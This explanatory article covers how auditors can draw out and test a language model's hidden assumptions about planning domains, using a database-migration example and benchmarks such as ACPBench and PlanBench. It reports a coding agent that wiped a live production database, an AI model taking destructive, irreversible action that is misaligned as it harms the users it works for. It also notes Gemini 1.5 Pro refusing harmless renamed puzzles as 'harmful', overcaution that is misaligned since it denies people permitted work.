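# Eliciting and Testing a Language Model's Implicit Assumptions About a Task Domain

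## Planning domains and the assumptions a planner makes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A program that does this is called a planner. Classical planners, which go back to the early 1970s, use a file where a person has specified when each action is possible and what it changes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write plans without such a file. A user describes the job in ordinary words and the model returns a list of steps.

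Those steps still depend on how the world works. A plan for repairing a website may depend on the backup being up to date, even if nobody has mentioned a backup. An implicit assumption is something that a model's plans depend on but nobody has written down. Eliciting such assumptions means drawing them out with questions and trial tasks. It is better to do this before anyone acts on a plan, since people otherwise discover a wrong assumption when a step fails or does damage.

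An auditor can read a classical planner's domain model, which describes a task's possible states, its actions, and when each action is possible and what it changes. A written domain model is one set out in a formal language or code that people can read and a planner uses directly. The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition. They meant the language to hold only the "physics" of a domain, which covers what facts there are, which actions are possible and what they do, but not advice on which action to try first. Fox and Long (2011) kept to that principle in *PDDL2.1*, which extended the language to time and numbers, though they granted that any model of a physical system simplifies.

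### A database migration in four actions

Suppose a company wants to change the schema of a live database, that is, the layout of its tables. Such a change, a migration, can fail halfway, so the team wants a backup to restore from. The backup is only good if it holds everything customers have entered, and it falls behind as soon as someone writes new data. Three facts are enough to describe the situation: `writes_stopped` (nobody can change the data), `backup_current` (the backup holds all the data entered so far) and `schema_new` (the new layout is in place). A state is one combination of true and false for these facts, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. In PDDL-like form the whole domain fits in a few lines:

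```
(define (domain migration)
  (:predicates (writes_stopped) (backup_current) (schema_new))

  (:action stop_writes
    :effect (writes_stopped))

  (:action take_backup
    :precondition (writes_stopped)
    :effect (backup_current))

  (:action resume_writes
    :effect (and (not (writes_stopped))
                 (not (backup_current))))

  (:action migrate
    :precondition (and (writes_stopped) (backup_current))
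    :effect (schema_new)))
```

A precondition is a fact that must hold for the action to be possible. An effect is a fact that the action makes true or, with `not`, false. So `take_backup` is possible only once writes have stopped, and it makes the backup current. `stop_writes` and `resume_writes` have no precondition, which in PDDL means they are always possible.

A planning problem adds an initial state and a goal to a domain, and the same domain can serve any number of problems. Here all three facts start out false and the goal is `schema_new`. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. The shortest plan here is `stop_writes`, `take_backup`, `migrate`. The manual for the database system PostgreSQL gives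 much the same order for an upgrade by backup. The first step is to make sure that nobody is updating the database, because the backup would leave out the changed data.

The rule for working out the next state is short. In the notation of Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021), in *D-VAL*, an action *a* is possible in a state *s* if all its preconditions are among the facts true in *s*, and the state that follows is

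γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*).

An action changes the state *s* by removing the facts it makes false (Del), then adding those it makes true (Add). All other facts stay the same. If the writes are stopped and the backup is current, `resume_writes` removes both facts and leaves none. Ghallab and colleagues built the same convention into PDDL, where an action leaves a fact unchanged unless its effects mention that fact. Forgetting to list an effect in a PDDL file therefore amounts to a rule that the action doesn't change that fact.

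### A mistake that ordinary plans do not show

If we remove the line `(not (backup_current))` from `resume_writes`, a backup still counts as current after customers start writing again. A planner using this version of the domain accepts the plan below, although the true rules forbid its last step.

| Step | Facts true afterwards under the true rules | Facts true afterwards under the mistaken rules |
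|---|---|---|
| `stop_writes` | `writes_stopped` | `writes_stopped` |
| `take_backup` | `writes_stopped`, `backup_current` | `writes_stopped`, `backup_current` |
| `resume_writes` | none | `backup_current` |
| `stop_writes` | `writes_stopped` | `writes_stopped`, `backup_current` |
| `migrate` | step not possible, no current backup | all three |

In a real company, this plan might well run without an error, because a database will usually carry out a schema change whether or not a fresh backup exists. But if the migration fails and the team restores the old backup, they lose everything customers entered between `resume_writes` and the second `stop_writes`.

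The mistake is hard to notice from outside. The two versions have the same preconditions and the same shortest plan, so asking what `migrate` requires gets the same correct answer under both. Of the 32 combinations of eight states and four actions, the versions give different outcomes for only four, which are `resume_writes` in each of the four states where a backup is current. Two of those states never arise from the usual start, because under the true rules no backup is current while writes are running. Someone who watches only everyday migrations, done in one go, will see no difference. The difference appears on unusual schedules, such as when the team takes the backup in the afternoon, reopens the shop for the evening and migrates at midnight.

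### A file that governs and a description that accompanies

A classical planner takes in the domain and the problem and searches for a sequence of actions that the listed rules allow, using no other information. If the file includes the line about the backup, every plan the planner returns will follow that rule, but otherwise the five-step plan above is as valid as any other. Renaming every fact and action to a random string doesn't affect how well the planner does, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

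Training adjusts a language model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next in a text. The model generates plans in the same way as any other text. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that the training texts contain many accounts of what people did and what happened next, so a model that learns to continue them may also learn what actions do. But predicting which action comes next in a story is different from predicting which outcome follows a given action. Zhu cautions that a model can produce plausible sequences without accurate knowledge of outcomes, and that ordinary language training gives little guarantee of accuracy on unfamiliar interventions or long chains of steps.

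This matters to an auditor because a language model will also write out a domain model on request. Given the migration job, it may well produce something close to the file above, including the line about backups. A stated assumption is anything the model writes about the domain, whether in answer to a question or in its written reasoning. The same weights produce both the stated assumptions and the plan, but the plan need not depend on the stated assumptions. A model could list the rule about backups and then break it, or omit the rule and still follow it. Experiments are needed to find out how often models do either.

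A language model given a correct domain file can still produce a plan that breaks its rules. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several language models the complete PDDL text of 360 new problems from eight domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time, solved 245. The best classical planner in the comparison solved 234 within its limits of half an hour and 8 GiB of memory per problem. GPT-3.5, a much older model, solved none. These results show that some language models can plan, but the researchers still checked every plan with VAL, a program that tests plans against the rules, and rejected those that failed. They needed this check because nothing in a language model guarantees soundness, the property of never proposing an action that the true rules forbid.

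They also ran the renaming test, replacing all names with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 245 solved problems to 231, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. The rules were identical in both versions, so something besides the rules had been helping. Gemini's written reasoning shows part of what helped, since the model often recognized a familiar puzzle from its structure alone, such as Sokoban, in which a worker pushes boxes around a grid. Such background knowledge is useful for solving benchmark problems. It is less clearly good for an auditor, because the model would use the same knowledge just as unnoticed where the usual rules do not apply.

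A case from July 2026 resembles the migration example. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* concerns a developer's report that a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had reset a live database while repairing its schema. The agent ran a command in the database tool Prisma and supplied the live database's address where the tool expects the address of a disposable "shadow" database. According to the AI Incident Database, Prisma then dropped all 22 tables, though most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's site, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without a prompt. In planning terms, the wipe is an effect of the command, and the database's address is a fact about the state. An error about either one could have led the agent to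 run the same command. Prisma's documentation warned against using one address for both databases, but nothing ensured that the agent's plan took the warning into account.

### What reading a written model gives an auditor

The first advantage is that every listed rule is visible. An auditor can check whether the backup line is in `resume_writes` without having to think of the right question beforehand. But written models have errors too, and nobody can list every condition that might stop an action from working, which philosophers and AI researchers call the qualification problem.

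An auditor can also check every case, which for the migration domain means going through 32 combinations by hand. The number of states doubles with every added fact, so twenty facts make more than a million. For larger domains it is better to reason about the rules than to list states. The program D-VAL does this to check whether two written domain models can solve the same problems for any set of objects. Shrinah and colleagues tried it on 75 comparisons built from 13 competition domains, and it confirmed the equivalence in less than 43 seconds each time. D-VAL cannot always determine whether two models are equivalent when two actions in a domain have the same effects, but any equivalence it proves also holds for problems nobody thought to test.

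The planner must also follow the same PDDL file that the auditor reads, so whatever the auditor establishes about the rules holds for every plan the planner makes from them. Without this, the other advantages would be much less useful. An auditor could read a language model's written account of the migration domain and check it just as exhaustively, but the model might not follow that account when it plans, so the findings might apply only to the account.

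Finally, a reader can compare two versions of a domain line by line. The correct and mistaken migration domains differ in one line, which any text-comparison tool would find. In 2008 a PostgreSQL user, Millman, found an error in much this way and reported it in *Documentation re upgrading*. The first step of the upgrade instructions was to make sure that the database *is* being updated, because someone had dropped a "not" when revising the sentence. Millman compared it with the older wording, which ruled out updates "during or after the backup". Today's PostgreSQL manual has the "not" again but lacks "or after", the condition that the five-step plan breaks. (The next step in the manual is to shut down the old server, so a reader who follows the steps in order is safe.) Two versions of a language model can't be compared this way, because they differ in billions of weights and none of the weights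 is labelled as being about backups.

Shrinah and colleagues count two models as equivalent if they solve the same problems, even by different steps. This comparison would miss the fault in the migration domain, because both versions can reach the new schema from every state and the fault is only in one of the routes.

Any test of a language model that is meant to replace reading the planner's file has to meet the standard set by these four properties: visible rules, checkable cases, a file the planner must follow, and versions an auditor can compare.

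### What an audit before delegation decides

An audit helps someone decide whether to hand planning over to the model, for which tasks, and with which checks. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) describes a user who has to judge whether an AI system will be safe, reliable or useful in a given situation, often without being able to inspect its software. In the paper's example, a customer is considering letting a robot deliver groceries. A customer might ask a human courier whether it is all right to carry refrigerated items in a regular bag, and would be concerned if the courier said "yes" in summer.

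The customer had to suspect the problem to ask that question, and there are many possible problems. Verma and colleagues count the possible domain models. For each pairing of an action with a fact, the action may require the fact to be true, require it to be false, or require neither, and it may make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. They exclude two of these nine combinations, the ones in which an action would bring about what it already requires. Seven remain, so two actions and five facts allow 7¹⁰ different domain models, about 280 million. By the same count, the migration domain, with four actions and three facts, allows 7¹², nearly 14 billion, including the true version and the one with the stale backup.

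An audit only needs to settle the differences between domain models that matter for the jobs at hand. It need not single out one model among 14 billion, and a language model's plans may not fit any of them consistently. Suppose a probe, a question or task designed to reveal one assumption, shows that a language model treats a backup as current after writes resume. The company could still let it plan migrations that run in a single maintenance window, where the mistake makes no difference, and have a person plan the split schedules. Or the company could let the model plan both kinds and add a check just before `migrate` that compares the time of the last backup with the time of the last write. That check is simple enough to be worth adding even if the probes don't establish whether the model makes this mistake.

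But writing a check requires knowing the rule. Corrêa and colleagues could discard every invalid plan because they already had the true rules of all eight domains in a file. A company that uses a language model because it has no such file cannot check its plans with VAL, and has to find the stale backup some other way.

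## Asking a model to state preconditions and effects

The easiest way to look for the stale backup is to ask the model about it. An auditor can ask in several ways, from "What has to be true before we migrate?" to "Write out the whole domain in PDDL". Each reveals some mistakes and hides others, and a few cause new ones.

### Open lists and closed questions

An open request names an action and asks the model to list its preconditions or effects without suggesting any, for example "List everything that must hold before `migrate`" or "List everything that `resume_writes` changes". The reply can include facts the auditor never thought of. A team that had forgotten about backups would probably find them mentioned there.

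Omissions from a model's list of preconditions and effects are harder to interpret. Models learn from text written by people, who leave out what their readers already know. Instructions for reopening a web shop after maintenance are unlikely to mention that the backup starts to go out of date once the shop reopens. If a model's list lacks this effect, the model may also ignore it when planning, or it may only be leaving out what such instructions usually leave out. Models also add cautions that suit almost any job, such as testing on a copy first or warning users in advance. These make a list look thorough, but the auditor learns little from them.

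The word "must" is also ambiguous. A database usually carries out a schema change without a backup, so a model that leaves backups out may be right about the software but wrong about the team's rules. The auditor should specify which one the question is about.

A closed question concerns a single fact, such as "Does `migrate` require a current backup?" The model has to address that fact, and its answer is easy to score. But the auditor has to suspect the rule before asking about it. The question also contains a hint, because people seldom ask about requirements that don't matter, so a model that would never have mentioned backups can still say yes.

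Yes/no questions also bias the answers, though the direction can vary by model. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on about 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts. In English, rewording a neutral question (is the clause valid or void?) as a yes/no question (is it valid?) made the models choose the second option, now worded as "no", 31% to 203% more often. Four of the five also said "no" more often when Braun asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant the opposite. Results in German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar lean towards "no", compared with multiple-choice questions about the same knowledge. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), however, some models leaned strongly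 towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

The remedy in that last benchmark is to compute accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is right and questions where "no" is right, and to report the lower figure. In the migration domain, four actions and three facts give twelve questions of the form "Does this action require this fact?", and only three have the answer "yes". A model that always answers "no" would have an overall accuracy of 75%, but the reported figure would be 0%. It also helps to ask the open question first and to start a fresh conversation for each closed one, so that the hint in one question can't affect the next answer.

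### Questions about a particular situation

The auditor can describe a state and an action and ask what is true afterward, instead of asking for a rule. Suppose writes are stopped, the backup is current and the old schema is in place, and the team then resumes writes. The auditor asks which of the three facts are true now. The correct answer is none, but a model that assumes the backup stays good will say it is still current. The model gets fewer hints than it would from a closed question, and it has to apply the rule to answer. However, the result covers only the state the auditor chose. If the backup is already out of date at the start, the correct and mistaken domains give the same answer.

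In *What's the Plan?*, Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024) asked seven models for the state after a sequence of actions in five planning domains. GPT-4 did best, with 69% of its answers correct. Across the models, success fell by an average of 80% between sequences of one action and sequences of seven. It is therefore better to ask about one action at a time if the aim is to find a wrong rule rather than to test the model's ability to track the state. A common mistake was to put an object in two places at once, such as a ball that was both in the robot's grip and still in room 2.

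The model's answer about the ball may partly depend on wording. In the PDDL version of that domain, a ball stops being "in" the room once the robot picks it up, whereas most people would say that it is both in the robot's hand and in the room. The migration example has the same problem. If a model takes "the backup is current" to mean "this is our latest backup", it is right to leave the fact true after writes resume. The auditor should define each fact in the question, in this case by saying that "current" means "the backup holds all the data entered so far".

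Asking the model to list every action that is currently possible tests the preconditions of all the actions at once. With writes stopped and the backup out of date, the correct list is `stop_writes`, `take_backup` and `resume_writes`. If the model adds `migrate`, it is missing the rule about backups, at least in this answer. If it leaves out `take_backup`, it has probably added a condition of its own. Leaving out `stop_writes` is weaker evidence of a mistake, because PDDL counts an action without preconditions as possible even when it is pointless, and people don't usually talk that way. A wrong list shows which action has the wrong preconditions but not which precondition is wrong, so the auditor has to ask again with one fact changed to find out.

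### A request for the whole file

A complete PDDL file requires the model to state preconditions and effects for every action at once. The auditor can read the file line by line, and a planner could even use it. Omitting an effect from a PDDL action, unlike omitting it from an open-ended list, amounts to claiming that the action does not have that effect.

The model also chooses which facts the file contains. If it writes `backup_exists` where the team needs `backup_current`, the file cannot express that a backup goes stale, even though every line may look right. The list of facts is therefore worth checking before the actions.

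Writing out a whole domain is also harder than answering one question about it. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, on planning questions. It correctly answered 57% of questions about which facts can never become true when it reasoned in words, but 35% when it had to write a Python program that encoded the domain and went through its states. Most failures came from errors in the programs, which often encoded the domain incorrectly. Across all 1,040 questions, the model's program listed the states correctly for only 325, and its answers to those were all correct. The programs were in Python rather than PDDL, but the experiment suggests that a faulty PDDL file may contain mistakes the model wouldn't make when answering a direct question.

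### Scoring a list against the true rules

Suppose a model, asked an open-ended question, lists five preconditions for `migrate`: writes have stopped, the backup is current, someone has tested the change on a copy, users have been notified, and the disk has enough free space. It lists only one effect of `resume_writes`, that customers can change data again.

Precision is the share of the listed preconditions and effects that are in the true domain model, and recall is the share of the true preconditions and effects that the language model listed.

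| List | Stated | True | Stated and true | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions of `migrate` | 5 | 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% |
| Effects of `resume_writes` | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

The F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), is a common way to combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*). It is 57% for the first list and 67% for the second, the one about `resume_writes`, but the second list is much worse for the company. A planner that follows all five preconditions in the first list does some unnecessary work, but it never migrates without a current backup. The second list omits the second effect of `resume_writes`, so a planner that uses it accepts the five-step plan that can lose an evening's orders.

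The direction of an error matters more than the number of errors. An extra precondition rules out plans that would have worked. A missing precondition lets in plans that the true rules forbid, and so does a missing effect that should have made a needed fact false. An invented effect can be just as bad, for instance if a model thinks that `migrate` makes its own backup. (For an action that needs a fact to be *false*, the two kinds of wrong effect swap places.)

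The auditor can weight the errors by estimating how many hours each would waste on the jobs the company plans to hand over. Suppose the company runs ten migrations a year, two of them with an evening's trading between backup and migration. One migration in twenty fails and needs the backup, and re-entering an evening's orders takes 400 hours. The missing effect then wastes an average of 2 × 1/20 × 400 = 40 hours a year. If each of the three extra conditions takes half an hour per migration, together they waste 3 × 0.5 × 10 = 15 hours a year. If the company never reopens the shop between backup and migration, only the extra conditions waste any time. The auditor should set these weights before seeing the answers, to avoid being tempted to excuse a model that did well otherwise.

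An incomplete reference can also make precision look too low. Running out of disk space can stop a migration, and it counts as an error above only because the three-fact domain doesn't mention disks. An auditor should check each extra item before dismissing it, since some may belong in the rules.

### Asking people whether they agree

A company without a written domain model has no reference to score against, but it can ask people, as Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) did for cooking in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*. They had GPT-4 write more than two thousand cooking plans of about twenty steps each, with the preconditions and effects of every step. GPT-4 also had to discard or rewrite any step whose preconditions no other step supplied or whose effects no other step used. The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) two copies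 of a much smaller model, FLAN-T5, on this material, one to produce an action's preconditions and the other to produce its effects.

Online annotators found 93% of a sample of GPT-4's material reasonable. They agreed with 77% of the preconditions and 70% of the effects from the fine-tuned models. When the researchers combined the parts to predict the whole state after an action, agreement was 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 samples. The 77% is compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 88%, so the gap between preconditions and effects may be due to chance. In a larger automatic test on 200 cases, the system correctly judged whether an action was possible 81.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the reference answers for that test came from the GPT-4 material.

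The annotators judged whether an answer looked reasonable and matched common sense, which is closer to measuring precision than recall. "Customers can change data again" is a reasonable effect of `resume_writes`, and a reader who agrees with it may not notice that the answer omits the backup. People who write their own list before seeing the model's are more likely to notice such an omission.

### Benchmarks with computed answers

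Researchers can measure omissions properly in domains that already have a written model, because a program can work out the correct answers. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) contains yes/no and four-option multiple-choice questions built from 13 such domains, covering seven tasks. The two basic tasks are to determine whether an action is possible and what it changes. The other five are to determine whether a fact can ever become true, whether an action can ever become possible, whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan, whether a step in a plan is unnecessary, and whether every plan must make a certain fact true at some point.

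The model reads a short English description, but the correct answers come from the PDDL, so the model has to supply some rules itself. For example, one description of trucks and packages doesn't mention that a package stops being "at" its location when someone loads it onto a truck.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, has open-ended versions of the tasks and adds an eighth, choosing a next action that brings the goal closer, for a total of 1,040 questions. For the basic tasks, the reference answer is a stored list. A program builds it by going through all actions and keeping those whose preconditions hold, or by comparing the states before and after an action. Other questions have many correct answers, so the checker tests the model's answer directly. If the model names an action that supposedly can never become possible, the checker runs a planner with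 that action's preconditions as the goal, and the answer is wrong if the planner reaches it. If the model names a fact that every plan must supposedly pass through, the checker looks for a plan that avoids it. In the migration domain, `backup_current` would pass this test because no plan reaches the new schema without it.

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) uses eight domains and sequences of up to 19 actions. Its six question categories cover the properties of one object, the whole state, which actions are possible, the effects of an action, counting, and combinations of these. Some questions are true/false, and others need a written answer. A planner produced the action sequences, a validator checked them, and a logic solver computed every state along the way. The written answers were too varied for exact matching, so another language model graded most of them, which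 makes those scores less dependable than those in ACPBench Hard.

The 2024 results are dated, but they show how much the question format matters. When Kokel and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a particular action was possible, it was right 97% of the time. With four options it scored 89%. Asked for all possible actions in ACPBench Hard, it scored 25%. Handa and colleagues found a similar weakness. In written answers after a single action, GPT-4o scored 83% on effects but 27% on which actions were possible. The models they tested also did about 12% worse on facts that were false than on facts that were true. This matters for detecting a stale backup, because the model has to recognize that a fact has become false.

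### Which questions remain hard

The newest ACPBench Hard scores are from July 2026, when Huang and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models. The table compares their scores for Qwen3.5-27B with the best score in the original tests, which included OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-OSS-120B.

| Question | Best in the original tests | Qwen3.5-27B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first impossible step in a plan | 78% | 93% |
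| List everything an action changes | 89% | 76% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 68% | 57% |
| Name a fact that every plan must pass through | 56% | 54% |
| List all actions possible now | 44% | 39% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 13% | 7% |

Even a model of this size can now find a broken step fairly reliably, but its complete lists of possible actions and its claims that something can never happen are not reliable. Among models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), larger size and longer reasoning helped with applying rules step by step, but hardly helped with working out what is reachable. Supplying candidate answers hid the weakness. On average, the models scored 82% on yes/no questions about possible actions, but only 16% when asked to list the actions themselves.

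Proprietary models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 would probably score higher, but Huang and colleagues left them out, partly because of the cost. In 2025 tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the older GPT-5 was already competitive with the classical planner LAMA on standard PDDL domains.

The scoring is also strict. A list of nine correct actions out of ten scores zero, and so does a list of ten correct actions plus an invented one. Kokel and colleagues regard invented actions as arguably worse than missing ones, because invented actions can lead a planner to produce plans that don't work, while missing actions only prevent it from finding some valid plans. When they gave partial credit for incomplete lists with no invented actions, o1-preview's score rose from 44% to 57%. The limit of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer may also have hurt some models. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out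 long reasoning before it answers, scored 5% on listing actions, while DeepSeek V3, the related model without the long reasoning, scored 21%.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model has the wrong rule. Kokel and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 the PDDL text, which states every rule, along with the English description. Its score for listing possible actions rose only to 32%, which means that most of its failures came from applying the rules. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen models, the numbers a model computes while it reads. For questions about what an action changes, the classifier told valid answers from invalid ones 88% of the time. In 45% of cases, it was right where the model's own verdict was wrong. The activations contained the information in some form, but the model's answer didn't reflect it. These results don't show whether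 the model would use that information when planning.

### Reciting the manual

A model's correct list of preconditions and effects may come from documentation it saw in training and have little to do with how it plans. Handa and colleagues found some evidence for this by adding indirect effects to familiar domains from planning competitions. In the blocks domain, they defined a block as "stable" if it stands on the table with nothing on top of it. GPT-4o answered none of the written questions about these additions correctly and often didn't mention the new facts, although the description it was given defined them. The researchers suspect it was reciting effects memorized from the public versions. o1-preview scored 18%. It identified most of the new facts but left some out of its final answers, so recitation can't be the whole explanation.

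The stale backup is also an indirect effect. Resuming writes leaves the backup file unchanged, but the file goes out of date as the database changes. The PostgreSQL manual no longer warns against updates after the backup, so a model that recites the manual would give the right preconditions for a migration but miss this effect of reopening the shop, as the model in the scoring example did. An auditor can make recitation less useful by asking about company-specific rules, or by changing a familiar rule and checking whether the answer changes with it.

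A model may know the preconditions and effects of actions without using them when it plans. In early trials for the cooking study, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 had this knowledge but "does not necessarily apply that knowledge when generating plan action sequences". They give no figures. Kokel and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Granite 8B, on ACPBench questions, and its accuracy on yes/no questions in the training domains rose from 51% to 96%. On a separate test of writing plans, its score rose from 24 to 44 in the blocks domain but only from 14 to 15 in Logistics, even though it had trained on Logistics questions. Planning also requires search, so the model may have known the rules but failed to find a sequence of actions that reached the goal. Even so, its answers would not have predicted its plans in Logistics. An auditor therefore has to observe a model's actions to find out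 whether they follow the rules it states.

A correct list shows that the model can state the rule when asked that way. If a later plan breaks the rule, the model probably didn't lack the information, and a reminder in the instructions may be enough to fix the plan. The list is also useful to the company even if the model copied it from a manual or doesn't follow it. A team that reads "resuming writes makes the backup out of date" can confirm this with its database administrator and add a check on the backup's age before `migrate`.

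## Changing facts and cross-checking answers

A model that recites a manual will tend to give the usual answer even when the situation has changed, because manuals describe the usual case. An auditor can look for this with a counterfactual probe, which means asking the same question again with one fact or rule changed and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

### Changing one fact

Suppose writes have stopped, the backup is current and the old schema is in place. The auditor asks whether `migrate` is possible, and the model correctly answers yes. In a new conversation, the auditor describes the same situation but with an out-of-date backup. The answer should now be no. If the model still answers yes, that answer doesn't take the backup into account. In a third conversation, the backup is current again, but the shop sells shoes instead of books. The answer should again be yes.

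An auditor who makes many such changes should report two error rates. The missed-change rate is the share of relevant changes after which the answer wrongly stayed the same. The false-change rate is the share of irrelevant changes after which the answer wrongly changed. A model that approves every migration has a false-change rate of zero but misses every relevant change. A model that says no whenever a description differs from the original makes the opposite errors, so it would look perfect to an auditor who tested only relevant changes. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes scores that balance accuracy on factual and counterfactual questions for a similar reason.

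A single accuracy figure hides a model's failure to update its answers, because most changes don't affect the correct answer. The migration domain has 12 pairs of states that differ in exactly one fact, and only four of those changes make `migrate` possible or impossible. A model that always gives the same answer would therefore treat eight of the 12 pairs correctly. For example, making the backup out of date has no effect if writes are running, since `migrate` is already impossible. Tests work best when they start from a state where the action is possible and remove one precondition at a time.

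To find the stale-backup mistake, the auditor has to change an event rather than a fact, because `migrate` has the same requirements in the correct and mistaken domains. Suppose the team takes a backup at five in the afternoon and wants to migrate at midnight. In one version the shop stays closed all evening, and in the other it reopens from six to eleven. The team can migrate only in the first version. Keeping the times the same matters because a model that answers no to both may be treating a seven-hour-old backup as too old.

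### Changing a rule

Some companies copy every new entry to the backup as it arrives, so the backup stays current after the shop reopens and the five-step plan is safe. The auditor can tell the model about this arrangement and ask about the midnight migration again. If the model still says no, it may be repeating the usual advice.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built tests of this kind for 11 tasks. They kept the reasoning needed for each task but changed a convention, for example by asking for sums in base 9 or by swapping the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game. They also asked a much simpler question about each new convention, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check whether the model had understood it. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4 when it reasoned step by step.

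| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Simple question about the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers (base 10, then base 9) | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predict a program's output (list positions start at 0, then at 1) | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal (knights and bishops swapped) | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows (premises contradict common sense) | 99% | 83% | 97% |

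The chess task is the closest to planning, because the rules about legal moves are preconditions. GPT-4 always correctly located the swapped pieces, but its judgments of whether openings were legal were little better than chance. Wu and colleagues did not conclude that the model was only reciting, because it usually did better than chance under changed rules and tended to do well on the changed versions of tasks it did well on in their usual form. But familiarity helped. GPT-4 was better at adding in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10.

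These figures are for a model from March 2023 and are now out of date. For planning tasks, the most similar tests with results from current models change the names but keep the rules the same.

### Changing the names

In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) tested whether models plan from the rules in the prompt or from what they already associate with words like "block" and "stack". Their benchmark includes Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, and "Mystery Blocksworld", which has the same rules but uses misleading or meaningless names. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 sets of names for Mystery Blocksworld. In one, the four actions are called "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast".

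The first results showed that models solved far fewer problems when the names were changed. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but only one of the 600 renamed ones. With a dictionary translating the strange names back to the normal ones, it still solved only 10%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved 587 ordinary problems, 317 with misleading names and 224 with random strings as names.

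Newer models have nearly closed the gap on problems of this size (three to five blocks). In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, without a planner. GPT-5-mini averaged 77%.

Renaming still lowers scores on harder problems. The renaming test by Corrêa and colleagues included Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Of the 45 problems in that domain, random names reduced the number Gemini 3.1 Pro solved from 34 to 31, GPT-5 from 21 to 12, and DeepSeek-R1 from 19 to 3. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it regularly recognized four of the eight renamed domains, including Blocksworld, and never recognized the other four. With random names, it solved seven fewer problems across the four domains it recognized and seven fewer across the four it didn't. The drop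 should have been larger in the unrecognized domains if recognition explained its success, so Gemini was evidently able to work from unfamiliar rules.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts of Blocksworld. Their language model produced valid plans for 67.5% of problems with the usual names and 40% when every fact was renamed. The extra failures were badly formed actions and actions that broke the rules.

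An auditor can test for an implicit assumption about backups by comparing the model's answers to two versions of one question, one with the real names and one with invented names, both with the rules written out. Renaming alone can't reveal the assumption, because the word "backup" is what brings it in. If the model answers the midnight migration question correctly with invented names but incorrectly with the real ones, its associations with backups have probably overridden the stated rule. If it answers correctly only with the real names, it was probably relying on those associations, and may answer incorrectly for a company with different rules.

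### Strange premises

A model may fail a counterfactual probe because it does not accept the premise. In the 2024 tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any of the Mystery Blocksworld questions on the grounds that answering would be harmful. Counting those refusals as wrong plans would not have measured its ability to plan, and the researchers left the model out of that comparison. Debnath and colleagues counted refusals separately and found none at any stage of renaming, so refusals don't explain their result.

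The simple questions that Wu and colleagues asked serve the same purpose for changed rules. GPT-4 could count in base 9 about 90% of the time, so misunderstanding the premise explains only a small part of its trouble with sums. The questions were less informative for Claude 1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, which got 48% of the counting questions and about 1% of the sums right, so it is unclear how much of its failure was due to arithmetic. The researchers chose the simple questions by intuition, so a correct answer shows only that the model understands the new rule superficially.

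Another control is to use premises that are true in some real setting. List positions start at 1 in the programming languages MATLAB and R, and the swapped chess position occurs in a real variant of the game. A backup that updates itself is a good premise for the same reason, but a backup that improves with age would not be.

Worked examples can also help. Adding 16 of them to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%, closing much of the gap with base 10, where its accuracy was almost 100%.

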